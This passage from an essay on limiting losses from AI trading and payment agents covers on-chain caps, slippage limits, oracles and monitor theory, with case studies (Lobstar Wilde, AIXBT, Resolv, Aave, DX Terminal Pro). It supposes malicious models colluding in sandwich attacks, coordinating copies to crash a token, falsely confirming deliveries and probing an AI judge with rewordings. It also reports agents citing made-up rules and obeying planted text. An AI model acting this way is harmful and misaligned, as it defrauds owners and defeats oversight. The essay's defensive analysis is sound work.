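If an agent trades and doesn't need to pay anyone, the vault's owner could forbid payments and allow only swaps between listed tokens, with the proceeds returning to the vault. The agent can swap tokens through an exchange contract, which holds a stock of each token and sets prices by formula. Because the price can move between the quote and the trade, traders set a slippage limit, the largest shortfall they will accept. With a 1% limit, a $20,000 swap must bring in tokens worth at least $19,800, or the contract reverses it.

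An owner can build such a limit from MetaMask's caveat on balance changes. The owner names a token, an account and an amount, and the caveat requires that the account's balance has risen by that amount. A fixed amount suits a single trade planned in advance. For trading in a moving market, the contract must calculate the minimum from a current price, and that price must not come from the agent. If the agent supplies the minimum itself, a malicious model can enter zero.

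A loss of the full 1% should not be considered rare. As Algithami explains, anyone can see pending transactions before they go into a block, and some traders make a living from this. In a "sandwich attack", a trader sees the vault's order to buy ether and buys ether first, which pushes the price up by almost 1%. The vault then buys at the worse price, which pushes it up a little further, and the trader sells at a profit. The vault's slippage limit allows this because the loss stays within 1%. A malicious model could arrange the same thing with a partner.

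If the daily cap counts swaps, the vault's agent can trade $400,000 in the 72 hours. Losing 1% of that costs $4,000, a hundredth of what it could lose if it were free to pay any address. In symbols, the loss from trading is at most

slippage limit × daily cap × number of calendar days.

This leaves out the value of what the agent has bought. By the end, the vault may hold $396,000 of some listed token, and if that token becomes worthless, the total loss is $400,000 again. The slippage limit ensures a fair price at the moment of the trade but doesn't protect against later falls. How much the owner can lose this way depends on which tokens are listed and how much of each the vault may hold. Limiting those holdings would require another cap.

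The daily cap matters for swaps even though no money seems to leave the vault. A contract that counts only payments to outsiders would register nothing when the agent swaps USDC for ether and back again. Without a cap on swaps of any kind, the agent could trade the whole vault each time and lose 1% of what remained:

$1,000,000 × 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ $500,000.

Half the money is gone after 69 swaps, although each swap stayed within a limit that looked strict. At one swap per block, this takes about 14 minutes. If the $20,000 cap applies to each swap, a swap can lose at most $200, and losing half the vault takes 2,500 swaps. At one swap per block, the agent would need a little over eight hours, still far less than 72.

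### Expiry

An expiry is a time stored in the permission. The contract compares it with the timestamp of the current block. In MetaMask's example, Alice lets Bob spend up to 10 USDC and adds a caveat that limits the delegation to seven days.

An expiry alone does not limit the loss, because an agent without caps can empty the vault in the first few minutes. It does stop a daily cap from resetting indefinitely when nobody is monitoring the agent. With a cap of $100,000 per calendar day and no expiry, the agent can empty the vault on the tenth day. A seven-day permission that begins at noon spans eight calendar days, so the agent can take $800,000. If each day is counted from the time the permission starts instead of from midnight, the agent can take $700,000.

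An expiry reduces the loss from the 72-hour fault only if the permission expires during the fault. The owner could issue permissions for 48 hours at a time. Each would span at most three calendar days, and the loss would drop from $400,000 to $300,000, provided nobody renewed the permission during the fault. Software that renews permissions automatically would remove this protection.

Coinbase's reference page uses 281474976710655 as an example expiry time. This is the largest number 48 bits can hold, and as a date it is almost nine million years away.

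### Settings that change in steps

An agent may also be able to adjust a setting, such as a fee, an interest rate or a cap. The contract can store the current value and reject any new value that differs from it by more than a fixed amount. If the contract also stores the time of the last change, it can limit how often the agent changes the setting.

Suppose the vault's owner lets the agent raise its own daily cap by up to 10% at a time, so that it can keep up with a busy season. The 10% limit provides no useful protection if the contract doesn't also limit the number of increases. At one increase per block, the agent can raise the cap from $100,000 to more than $1,000,000 in 25 increases, which take five minutes.

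With one step per calendar day, the cap rises to $110,000 on the first day and then to $121,000, $133,100 and $146,410 on the next three. Over the four days that the fault can affect, the agent can take $510,510, compared with $400,000 under a fixed cap. If the contract also prevents the cap from ever exceeding $120,000, the loss is at most $470,000. The main benefit of a step limit is therefore time, since a rise of 10% a day gives the owner a few days to notice before the damage is much worse, although a gradual rise is also easier to overlook than a tenfold jump.

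### The tip from Lobstar Wilde

The agent Lobstar Wilde is probably the best-known case in which a simple cap would have prevented most of the loss. It ran on Solana, a separate blockchain whose coin is SOL. Its operator, pashpashpash, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and permission to do whatever it liked. Strangers created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money.

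Then the agent's software crashed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the operator had to start a new session. The agent read its old conversations and resumed its habit, but had lost all record of the 5%. When a man asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of the token and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them, and sent them all. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) attributes the mistake to a decimal error instead.

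Accounts of the amounts differ as well. The operator says the agent meant to give about $300 and gave away roughly $450,000, while Marino and Juels put the intended tip at $100. According to HodlFM, a crypto news site, the tokens had a market value of $441,788, but the agent itself posted a figure of a quarter of a million dollars, and the recipient sold them at once for a little over $40,000. A gap between market value and sale proceeds is normal for a thinly traded token, because selling a large amount drives the price down. A cap in dollars would therefore have needed a rule for valuing the tokens.

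A cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked this one at any of the valuations. It would also have allowed the other payments the operator describes, which were tips of a few hundred dollars and fees of $500 to people who ran errands. But the operator had funded the wallet with SOL, and the loss was in a token he hadn't put there, so caps on SOL alone would not have stopped it. A safer rule is to block transfers of any token that has no cap of its own. At the market price, the intended $300 came to about 36,000 tokens, so a cap of 100,000 tokens per transfer would have limited the loss to around $840. An allowlist of payees was not an option because the agent's routine was to give money to strangers.

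### The two replies that cost AIXBT $100,000

The trading agent AIXBT lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, and nobody outside the project can say for certain how. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* quotes the agent as saying that it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon". Someone affiliated with the project denied that anyone had tricked the agent, and said that a hacker got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer. Marino and Juels call the incident a command injection attack, which is closer to the agent's account than to the team's. The agent's account is weak evidence, since the agent also seems to have claimed that the loss was only 30 ether.

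A cap in a contract would have worked the same way under either account, as long as the dashboard couldn't be used to change it. The size of the cap matters more than which account is correct. Under the vault's limits, two payments could have taken at most $40,000. But the hacker could presumably have queued five replies instead of two, and five payments of $20,000 would have taken $100,000, the full amount AIXBT lost. The daily cap would have had to be well below that to reduce the loss much.

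### Resolv's missing maximum

The March 2026 exploit of Resolv shows what happens when a contract limits an amount in only one direction, though no published account describes an AI model being involved. Resolv issues USR, a token meant to be worth a dollar. Customers deposited USDC, and a service on Resolv's servers checked each deposit and told the contract how many USR to create. CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* confirms that attackers obtained the service's signing key. The contract enforced a minimum number of USR per request but no maximum.

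Rekt's *Resolv Labs* relays Resolv's own post-mortem, which QuillAudits dates to 4 April. By that account, the attackers breached another project and obtained a contractor's login for the code-hosting site GitHub. From there they got into Resolv's cloud servers and gave themselves permission to use the key. They deposited 100,000 USDC and created 50 million USR. About two hours later they deposited another 100,000 and created 30 million more. They sold what they could for roughly $25 million in ether.

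The minimum was a slippage limit. According to cointegrity's *A Deepdive into the Resolv Labs Hack*, it protected customers from receiving too little, but nothing compared the amount created with the deposit. If the contract had refused to create more than 1.01 USR for each USDC, the first request would have yielded at most 101,000 USR. This rule wouldn't have needed an outside price, because both tokens were supposed to be worth a dollar. A limit on the growth of the total supply would have helped less. Rekt puts the value of all USR at roughly $100 million before the attack, so a limit of 5% a day would still have let the attackers create about 5 million USR in a day.

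Resolv said the assets backing USR, about $141 million, were intact. Rekt reports that only $0.5 million left through redemptions before the company paused its contracts. The loss fell on people who held USR or lent against it. Seventeen minutes after the attackers created their first batch of USR, it traded at $0.025. A daily cap on withdrawals of the backing assets could therefore have worked perfectly and made almost no difference.

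Some lenders faced the same problem as the vault when a listed token collapsed. On Morpho, a lending platform, firms known as curators manage pooled deposits and choose which loan markets may receive them. Several had turned on software that automatically moved deposits into markets that accepted USR as collateral, and every transfer went to a market the curator had approved. Those markets used a fixed price and still valued USR at a dollar, so people could borrow USDC against USR that was nearly worthless. Rekt estimates that the curators' vaults supplied about $6.2 million after the exploit began, 96% of it from vaults run by one firm, Gauntlet.

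The curators cut their caps for USR markets to zero, but this didn't fully solve the problem, because Morpho lets anyone supply money to a market in a vault's name, whatever the cap. According to Rekt, an attacker probably used a short-term loan to gain a large share in a vault, supplied USDC to the broken market on the vault's behalf, and borrowed that USDC against USR. The curator 9summits intervened within 40 minutes of the first batch of USR, but still recorded 32 attack transactions against its vault and $41,000 of residual bad debt.

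## Harm done by actions the rules permit

Vaults lost money in USR markets that their curators had approved. The approvals worked as written, but the Rule premise failed. Whether an owner can write a rule that keeps harm under the ceiling depends on the kind of harm. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules a contract or similar program can enforce.

### Rules with a definite moment of failure

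Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. Anderson's reference monitor fits this description, and so does a wallet contract, which receives requests one at a time and can only accept or refuse them. Schneider's basic monitor ends the run, while the contract lets the agent try again after a refusal. But Schneider notes that allowing another attempt doesn't let a monitor enforce more rules.

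He showed that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties". The term has a technical meaning here: whenever a run breaks the rule, there is a definite step by which it has done so beyond repair. If Γ is the set of permitted runs and σ is a run outside it, then for some step i

σ[..i] followed by τ is outside Γ, for every continuation τ,

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. The monitor needs this because it can't see the future. It has to decide on the steps taken so far, and if there is never a step at which the rule is definitely broken, there is never a step at which to intervene.

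The research firm's cap of 200 USDC a day is a rule of this kind. The day's total can only rise, so a payment that takes it to 201 breaks the rule whatever happens later. The same is true of any ceiling on a harm that only accumulates. Schneider's result therefore doesn't rule out a spending limit, as long as the contract can measure what the owner wants to limit.

"The supplier's invoice will be paid eventually" is not a rule of this kind, because however long the invoice has gone unpaid, the agent could still pay it later. Schneider gives the example of a shop that owes a customer a service. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but if the shop stops working altogether, it breaks no rule the monitor can enforce.

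A deadline makes it clear when the rule has been broken, but the contract still can't enforce the rule because, as Schneider points out, a monitor cannot stop time from passing. If the invoice is due on Friday and the agent has done nothing, the contract has no request to refuse. A wrong or malicious model can therefore do serious harm without submitting a transaction, for example by letting an insurance policy lapse or by failing to add collateral before a lender sells off what the firm has pledged.

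The rule "the purchase was wise" fails for a different reason. An unwise purchase happens at a definite step, but the ledger doesn't contain the facts that make it unwise. The dataset might duplicate one the firm already owns, or the project it was for might have ended last week. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the earlier theory to AI agents that use tools and separates rules about data from rules about meaning. A program can check a daily cap for each recipient by keeping one counter per recipient and day. But to check that an email contains no personal information, it has to rely on a judge, usually another AI model, that will sometimes be wrong.

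### Monitors that change actions

Two years after Schneider's paper, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can also insert actions, or suppress an action and let the program continue. In one of their examples, a customer in a market takes some apples and must pay for them. The monitor withholds the action of taking the apples until the customer pays, then lets both actions through together.

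How much this adds depends on what is known about the program beforehand. If the program may take any actions in any order, a monitor that never interferes with a compliant run can still enforce only safety properties. But if every run is known to end with a stop signal or a timeout, the monitor can at that point finish what the program left undone, such as releasing a locked file.

A contract could similarly help with the supplier's invoice. The firm puts 40 USDC into a separate contract, and the supplier can collect it from the due date, so the agent can no longer prevent the payment by doing nothing. But somebody has to deposit the money first, and the supplier has to submit the request.

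A monitor can't control what other people do. Bauer and colleagues note that it can't supply a person's missing signature without that person's private key. Ray gives the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A monitor that can hold a payment back could wait for the confirmation and then release both, but this doesn't work if the supplier confirms only after being paid. A monitor that must decide immediately can't enforce the rule, because it can't take back a payment it has already allowed. None of these monitors can determine whether the purchase was wise.

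### Three weeks of trading with real ether

DX Terminal Pro, a trading contest held on Base in early 2026, was a large test of agents that had wide freedom within hard limits on their powers. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe the contest in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. They belong to DXRG, which built and ran the contest, and much of their data comes from its internal logs. At launch, DXRG warned depositors that agents might act unpredictably and that real capital was at risk.

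Users funded 3,505 vaults, at most one per wallet. For 21 days, each vault's agent could trade 12 memecoins, joke tokens whose price depends mostly on attention. The agents traded with more than 5,000 ether, and their trades totaled about $20 million. All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3-235B, with the same prompt template. The software called the model 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners couldn't choose trades, but they set five sliders, wrote a strategy in ordinary language, and could pause the agent or withdraw ether it hadn't invested.

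The limits on the agents sat in three places:

| Place | Limits |
|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Sliders for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification; the owner's written strategy |
| Off-chain checks | Valid token, sufficient balance, slippage, position size, no malformed or impossible orders |
| Vault contract | Agent's account may submit swaps, but may not withdraw funds, change settings, strategies or ownership, or call other contracts |

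The owner could also set a maximum trade size, between 5% and 100%, and a maximum slippage, between 0.1% and 50%. The contract's documentation lists both settings, but Barton and colleagues group them with other "backend" constraints, so it isn't clear how far the contract itself enforced them. It's also unclear how far it enforced the list of permitted tokens. Enforcement by the contract would matter if a thief obtained the agent's key and skipped the off-chain checks. The thief couldn't withdraw ether, but anyone can create a token and a market for it on Uniswap, the exchange the contest used. Unless the contract itself checked the token, the thief could take a vault's ether by swapping it for a worthless token of their own.

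Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of submitted trades settled successfully. This figure excludes orders that the off-chain checks rejected, and it doesn't measure whether the trades were a good idea.

### Mistakes found before the launch

DXRG revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks of testing before the contest opened. Most of the failures it found were bad reasons for trades that the rules allowed. In one test population, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that the model had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Rewording the prompt reduced this to 3%. In another version, moving one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of decisions that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%.

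The contest periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. When this happened to a token called DOGPANTS in testing, the price crashed, and the agents submitted 4,938 sell orders in three hours. Holding could have been better because of the compensation, but the prompt described the crash before the payout. This ordering misled a whole population of agents at once, and they could act on it without breaking any limit. DXRG rewrote the passage to put the payout first.

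### What happened inside the limits

In the live contest, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour on the third day. The agents all read the same market data, so although they didn't message each other, each purchase raised the trading volume and price trend that the next agent saw. Selling could be just as concentrated. In the largest episode, agents sold POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between one agent and the next.

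Barton and colleagues count 3,878 "sell cascades" over the 21 days, defining a cascade as at least 10 vaults selling the same token within 10 minutes. That threshold is low for such a busy market. The agents took roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain, an average of about eight per token every 10 minutes if all 12 tokens traded throughout. Ten sales in 10 minutes is above average but not necessarily a panic. The FEET and POOPCOIN episodes are better evidence of crowding than the total number of cascades.

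The researchers also report that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the token. They take this as a sign that one model can behave differently when owners give it different settings. But a period with 400 sales and one purchase would also count, so the figure is compatible with severe crowding.

Nobody has isolated the cause of the cascades. Barton and colleagues think the shared model, prompt and market data probably amplified them, but human traders also rush into fashionable tokens, and the contest had no comparison group with different models. The live run does show that nearly half the vaults could make the same bet within an hour while every agent kept to its permissions.

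Many owners also ended up with less than they put in. Among the 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, 41% finished in profit after fees, the highest share of any active group. Owners chose their own settings, so this doesn't show that the sliders helped.

Fees alone could have caused large losses. Each swap cost 2.3%, and a vault that swaps everything it holds 30 times keeps

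0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.498

of its value, even if prices never move and slippage is zero. An agent that traded every time the software called it could do this in two to two and a half hours. With trades limited to 5% of the vault, each swap costs about 0.115% of the total, and losing half takes about 600 swaps, or 40 to 50 hours. The actual agents were much calmer, with about 86 on-chain actions per vault over the three weeks. But that restraint came from the model, its prompt and its instructions, all of which a worst-case calculation has to ignore.

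### One fault in a thousand vaults

A limit on each vault doesn't keep the total loss from a shared fault small. Suppose a thousand owners use copies of the same agent, each with a lifetime cap of $1,000. Each owner's cap holds, but if one fault affects all the copies, the owners can lose $1,000,000 together, and no single contract records that total.

If 1,000 copies of a model can each lose $1,000, and each has a 1% chance of losing all of it, the expected total loss is $10,000 whether or not the failures are linked. The chance of a much larger loss depends on whether they are. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail, and the chance that more than 25 do is less than 1 in 10,000. If all the copies share a fault, there is a 1% chance of losing the full $1,000,000. An insurer could cover the independent failures for a modest premium, but would need to hold $1,000,000 against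 the shared fault.

People with no agent can lose as well. Suppose the thousand copies each hold $1,000 worth of a token, and its main exchange contract holds $1,000,000 each of the token and USDC. Under the common formula that keeps the product of the two amounts constant, one copy's sale lowers the price by about 0.2%. If all thousand sell, the contract ends up with twice as many tokens and half as much USDC, and the price falls by 75%. Each sale loses only about 0.1% to slippage if it is quoted at the latest price, so a 1% slippage limit doesn't stop any of them. Lenders may then sell the collateral of people who borrowed against the token, even if those people have never used an AI agent.

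A malicious model could arrange this deliberately. Its copies wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out the same plan, such as selling a certain token just after the daily caps reset at midnight UTC. An accomplice who had bet against the token would profit. Nothing in the published account of DX Terminal Pro suggests that its agents did anything like this.

### How alike are different models?

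If copies of one model fail together, owners could spread the risk by using several models. How much this helps depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trade into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and a remainder. For N agents whose remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average remainder is

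(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so mixing models could remove only about half of the variance. Models with higher general ability were more alike, but two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. The 21 pairs they compared all came from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence for the link with ability than 21 independent pairs would be.

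Similar behaviour can also be useful. The same researchers simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents received accurate information about the asset's value, prices moved closer to that value as agents replaced more of the random traders. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up only of agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measures obedience to planted text. An attacker might use such text to compromise many agents at once.

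There is also evidence that language models herd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee repeated a well-known herding experiment with language models in place of finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals, and copied the crowd less often. This is reassuring about imitation but less so about shared faults, because agents that ignore one another can still act together if they draw the same conclusion from the same facts. Participants in the experiment had private information to follow, while the DX Terminal Pro agents all read the same market data.

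It is uncertain how far any of this applies to large markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, describes simultaneous exits and flash crashes as plausible mechanisms and treats simulations as a way to form hypotheses. Even so, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) lists reports from the Bank of England, the International Monetary Fund and others that identify concentration and correlation as threats to financial stability.

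### What tighter rules would cost

An owner could prevent much of this harm by tightening the rules. A cap of $100 per copy would reduce the shared loss from $1,000,000 to $100,000. Stricter rules are also easy to add. Schneider showed that when several monitors check the same program, together they enforce all their rules, and that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one.

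But a stricter rule also refuses actions that would have done no harm, and the strictest refuses everything. Bauer and colleagues say that a monitor that halts every program enforces any rule, in a weak sense. The research firm might need less than 60 USDC on most days and 180 USDC for a dataset once a month. A cap of 60 USDC would reduce its worst daily loss by 70%, but it would also block the dataset purchase every month unless the owner stepped in.

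The DX Terminal Pro vaults show the same problem with trading. If an owner allowed two trades a day of at most 5% of the vault each, fees could take no more than about 5% of the vault in 21 days. But an agent that had put the whole vault into one token would need ten days to sell it. If the token collapsed during that time, the owner could lose far more from being unable to sell than from fees. A shared rule to prevent cascades of selling, such as refusing the eleventh seller in ten minutes, would protect the price for a while but trap the owners whose agents were slowest.

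Tighter caps also don't limit the number of copies. Each owner sets a cap for one vault, so the combined cap grows with every new customer. An exchange contract could cap the combined sales of all the agents, but then one agent, or an attacker, could use up the allowance and keep the others from selling.

For rules about meaning, Ray shows a limit on how well even a smarter check can refuse bad requests without also refusing good ones. A judge scores each request, and the owner blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad requests but blocks more good ones. For each rate of missed bad requests, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked good ones, and no combination of judges working from the same information can do better. If the owner will accept almost no missed bad requests, the only rule that meets that requirement may be one that blocks everything.

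More information, such as last month's invoices or a description of the project, can improve the choice. But a threshold that worked on old records may not work once the check is running, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. For example, an agent refused a purchase of 180 USDC might ask for three purchases of 60 USDC instead. Ray also finds that ordinary test results are an unreliable guide when an attacker can reword the request.

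Checks don't always make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple programs that inspect an agent's requests to change a database. In some tasks, blocking a forbidden change improved both safety and the agent's success, because the change would have corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish. A wallet rule that stops a payment of 4,000 USDC on a 40 USDC bill has both benefits too. Safety and usefulness conflict when a rule blocks a kind of request that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, like a large purchase or a sudden sale.

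### Hard caps on-chain and judgement off-chain

A contract can enforce caps while off-chain checks handle questions of judgement. Gong, who favours a similar division, calls the goal "bounded autonomy". He argues that the infrastructure is valuable because it widens the set of actions an owner can safely delegate, and that freedom for the agent is not worth having for its own sake. On this view, the right cap lets the agent do the most useful work at a worst-case loss the owner can afford.

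For the research firm, the contract would enforce the 200 USDC cap and a list of suppliers. An off-chain judge, with access to the firm's records, would decide whether each purchase suits the current project. If the judge catches nine out of ten bad purchases, the firm's expected loss from them falls by about 90%. The worst-case loss is still 200 USDC a day, because a compromised or malicious model may find the requests the judge misses, or somebody may switch the judge off.

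The owner should therefore choose the cap as if the judge didn't exist. This is hard to keep doing, because once the judge has worked well for six months, a cap of 200 looks needlessly low. But an owner who raises it to 2,000 is relying on the judge to protect the additional 1,800. Owners who buy the same judge also share its mistakes. A message that gets past it in one vault may get past it in a thousand, and the total loss then depends on the caps and the number of vaults.

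## Contracts that are given false information

A good rule can still allow harm if the facts it uses are false. The research firm's cap of 200 USDC a day avoids this problem because the contract can check it using only the request and the ledger. Many other limits depend on facts from outside the ledger, such as the price of ether or whether a dataset has arrived.

### Facts from outside the ledger

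A contract can't look up a price on a website. As Algithami explains, Ethereum guarantees that a transaction gives the same result whenever and wherever a computer runs it. If contracts could look up prices, two computers running the same transaction a second apart could get different prices from an exchange's website and then disagree about whether a payment went through.

Somebody therefore has to put the price on the ledger first. An oracle service collects prices off-chain and signs a transaction that stores the price in its own contract, where other contracts can read it. The firm's wallet can verify that the price came from the oracle's account, but not that it is correct.

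| Limit | Outside fact it needs |
|---|---|
| At most 10 ether per payment | None |
| At most $20,000 in ether per payment | Price of ether |
| A swap must bring in at least 99% of market value | Prices of both tokens |
| A loan may not exceed 80% of the collateral's value | Prices of the collateral and the debt |
| Pay the supplier when the dataset arrives | Whether it arrived |
| One free trial per customer | Who owns which address |

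Even an allowlist depends on outside information when the owner writes it. The contract stores only an address, and the owner relies on another source for the claim that it belongs to the data supplier. If the owner copied the address from a forged email, the contract will enforce the list as written and pay the thief.

### A price reported at a tenth of its true value

Suppose the $1,000,000 vault from the earlier examples holds 500 ether instead of USDC, at a true price of $2,000 each. Its caps are still $20,000 per payment and $100,000 per day, but the contract now has to convert them into ether. At the true price, the agent can send up to 10 ether per payment and 50 per day.

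If the oracle reports a price of $200, the same caps allow 100 ether at a time and 500 a day. The agent can empty the vault in five payments, and the contract will record each one as exactly $20,000. In general, if the true price is p and the reported price is q, a cap of C dollars lets through ether worth

C × p/q.

A slippage limit fails in the same way. With a 1% limit and a reported price of $200, the contract will let the agent sell an ether for as little as $198, so a swap can lose about 90% of its value instead of 1%.

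If the oracle instead reports $20,000, the caps allow only one ether at a time. The owner can't pay large bills, but the vault is safe. A lender is at risk when the price is too high, because people can borrow more than their collateral is worth. If the price is too low, the lender sells off the collateral of borrowers who were keeping to the terms. An oracle that serves both kinds of contract therefore can't be made safe by erring in one direction.

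The vault's owner can reduce the danger by adding a second cap in ether, say 60 a day. The vault can then lose at most 60 ether a day to a false price, or $120,000 at the true price. But someone has to keep the second cap up to date. If ether really falls to $1,000, the agent can spend only $60,000 a day until the owner raises the cap. Writing a fixed price into the code would remove the need for an oracle, but the price would be false once the market moved. The lenders who had fixed the price of USR at a dollar went on valuing it at a dollar after it collapsed.

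### Three safeguards and what they cost

An oracle can take the median, or middle value, of several sources. If three sources report about $2,000 and two report $200, the median is still about $2,000, whereas the average would be $1,280. An attacker has to corrupt three of the five sources to control the median. But sources that copy their prices from the same exchange act as one source. When the true price moves quickly, the median stays at the old level until a third source has caught up.

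Averaging the price over time makes brief manipulation less effective. If an attacker holds the price at $200 for one minute, a 30-minute average falls only from $2,000 to $1,940, and the vault's caps let through about 3% too much. But the average also lags behind real changes. If the true price halves to $1,000 and stays there, the average is still about $1,667 ten minutes later. A lender that allows loans of up to 80% of the collateral's value would then lend $1,333 against an ether worth $1,000, and a borrower who never repays makes $333 per ether.

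The third safeguard is a limit on how fast the reported price can move. With a limit of 5% per hour, someone who controls every source can only lower the reported price to $1,900 in the first hour. But if ether's market price really halves, the reported price takes 14 hourly steps to catch up, and the safeguard keeps it wrong until then.

All three limit the effect of sudden changes, so they also delay the contract's response to a real crash, which looks much like an attack for the first few minutes. How much delay an owner should accept depends on the use. The vault's owner can accept a delayed price, particularly if the vault also has a cap in ether, but a lender may lose more from the delay than from the attacks it prevents.

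### The Aave liquidations of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, a safeguard of this kind caused about $26 million in wrongful sales on Aave, a lending platform. Borrowers there pledge tokens as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too close to the debt, outsiders called liquidators may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount.

wstETH, a popular form of collateral, is a token that represents ether earning interest. Its exchange rate against stETH, a related token, rises slowly as the interest builds up. An attacker who pushed the reported rate up could borrow against value that didn't exist, so Aave caps the rate with a system called CAPO. The cap starts from a reference rate on a reference date and rises at a fixed pace. If the reported rate is above the cap, Aave uses the cap instead.

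Chaos Labs, the firm that operated the oracle behind these updates, explained the failure in *Post-Mortem* on Aave's governance forum. The reference rate stored in the contract was 1.1572, and nobody had updated it for over a year. Chaos Labs' software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier. The contract lets the reference rate rise by at most 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919. The reference date had no such limit, so the software set it to seven days earlier.

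Together, the new entries put wstETH's rate at 1.1919 a week earlier. Judging by its usual growth, the rate had actually been at that level most of a year earlier. Adding a week's permitted growth to 1.1919 gave a ceiling of about 1.1939, roughly 2.85% below the true rate. Aave began valuing the collateral at this ceiling, so borrowers with a margin of less than about 2.9% could now be liquidated.

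Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Most of the $26 million repaid the borrowers' debts, so their net loss was far smaller. Chaos Labs put the liquidators' gains at about 499 ether, or roughly $1 million at the prices these figures imply. About 382 ether of that came from the false price, and most of the rest was the bonus that liquidators normally earn. The next day, TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* proposed refunding 512.19 ether, of which Aave's treasury would pay 357.56 after recoveries.

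*Post-Mortem* stresses that Aave incurred no bad debt, meaning loans no longer covered by their collateral. That is true, but the ceiling exists to prevent bad debt, and here the harm fell on borrowers.

The 3% limit was part of the cause. Without it, the update would have gone through in one step and, by the same arithmetic, the ceiling would have been about 1.230, just above the true rate of about 1.229. Each entry changed by no more than the contract allowed, but the two entries were safe only in combination, and no rule in the contract compared them.

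On the forum, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility but described the cause as a narrow edge case that could arise only because the reference rate was so old. It added that CAPO had run for about two years without a false alarm. LlamaRisk, another risk adviser to Aave, attributed the failure more directly to the off-chain software, since the contract's 3% limit was known and fixed. The update was the first from a newly deployed automated agent, though neither firm says the agent contained an AI model. LlamaRisk argued that a trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have exposed the fault. It wants reviewers of such agents to ask in advance what the most extreme permitted update would do, but a reviewer who answered that question by testing one setting at a time could still have missed this failure.

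An obvious fix is to forbid the ceiling from falling below the reported rate, but Chaos Labs objects that this would defeat the ceiling's purpose, because a manipulated rate is a reported rate above the ceiling. Chaos Labs chose instead to add a check to its own software that rejects any update that would set the ceiling at or below the current rate. That should catch a repeat of the March error, but the check runs off-chain, so Aave's users have to trust Chaos Labs to run it. A ceiling can also be too loose. In a separate proposal, LlamaRisk warned that old reference rates had left some ceilings well above the real rates, which gives an attacker room to overprice collateral.

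### A model as player and a model as judge

A price has a true value that several sources can report, but deciding whether the supplier delivered what the firm ordered requires judgement, and a developer might give that decision to an AI model.

The worst arrangement is to have the agent that made a purchase confirm its delivery. Suppose a contract releases 180 USDC once the firm's purchasing agent confirms that a dataset has arrived. A wrong model may confirm an empty file, a compromised one will confirm whatever the attacker wants, and a malicious one can confirm a delivery from an accomplice. Requiring confirmation then adds no protection beyond the daily cap. It is better to have a separate model check the delivery, although a copy of the same model could make the same mistake.

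*Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (Buterin, 2024) sorts the combinations of AI and blockchains into four groups. According to The Block's summary, *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024), AI can be a player in a game, an interface to the game, its rules, or its objective. A trading agent is a player, and a model that decides who gets paid is part of the rules.

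Buterin considered players the most promising and the easiest to get right, because the mechanism around them can stay roughly the same. An exchange contract treats a model's trade the same as a person's. He expected applications that depend on a single trusted AI to be the most difficult, and wrote that "it is worth treading carefully" with them when the stakes are high. The Digital Speaker's *AI in Crypto's Arena* gives AI judges as an example of what he warned against.

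His reason, as summarized in Ben's Bites' *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications by Vitalik*, was that the two fields' security practices conflict. In cryptography, code has to be open before people can trust it. But opening an AI model, or even its training data, makes it much easier to attack.

Suppose the judge's model is public, and one in 1,000 rewordings of a supplier's delivery note makes it approve a worthless dataset. The supplier can run the model privately and try 5,000 rewordings. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding one that works is over 99%. The supplier then submits only that one, and the contract receives what looks like an ordinary request. If the model is secret, the supplier can't test rewordings in advance, but the firm can't tell which model gave the verdict or whether the operator changed it.

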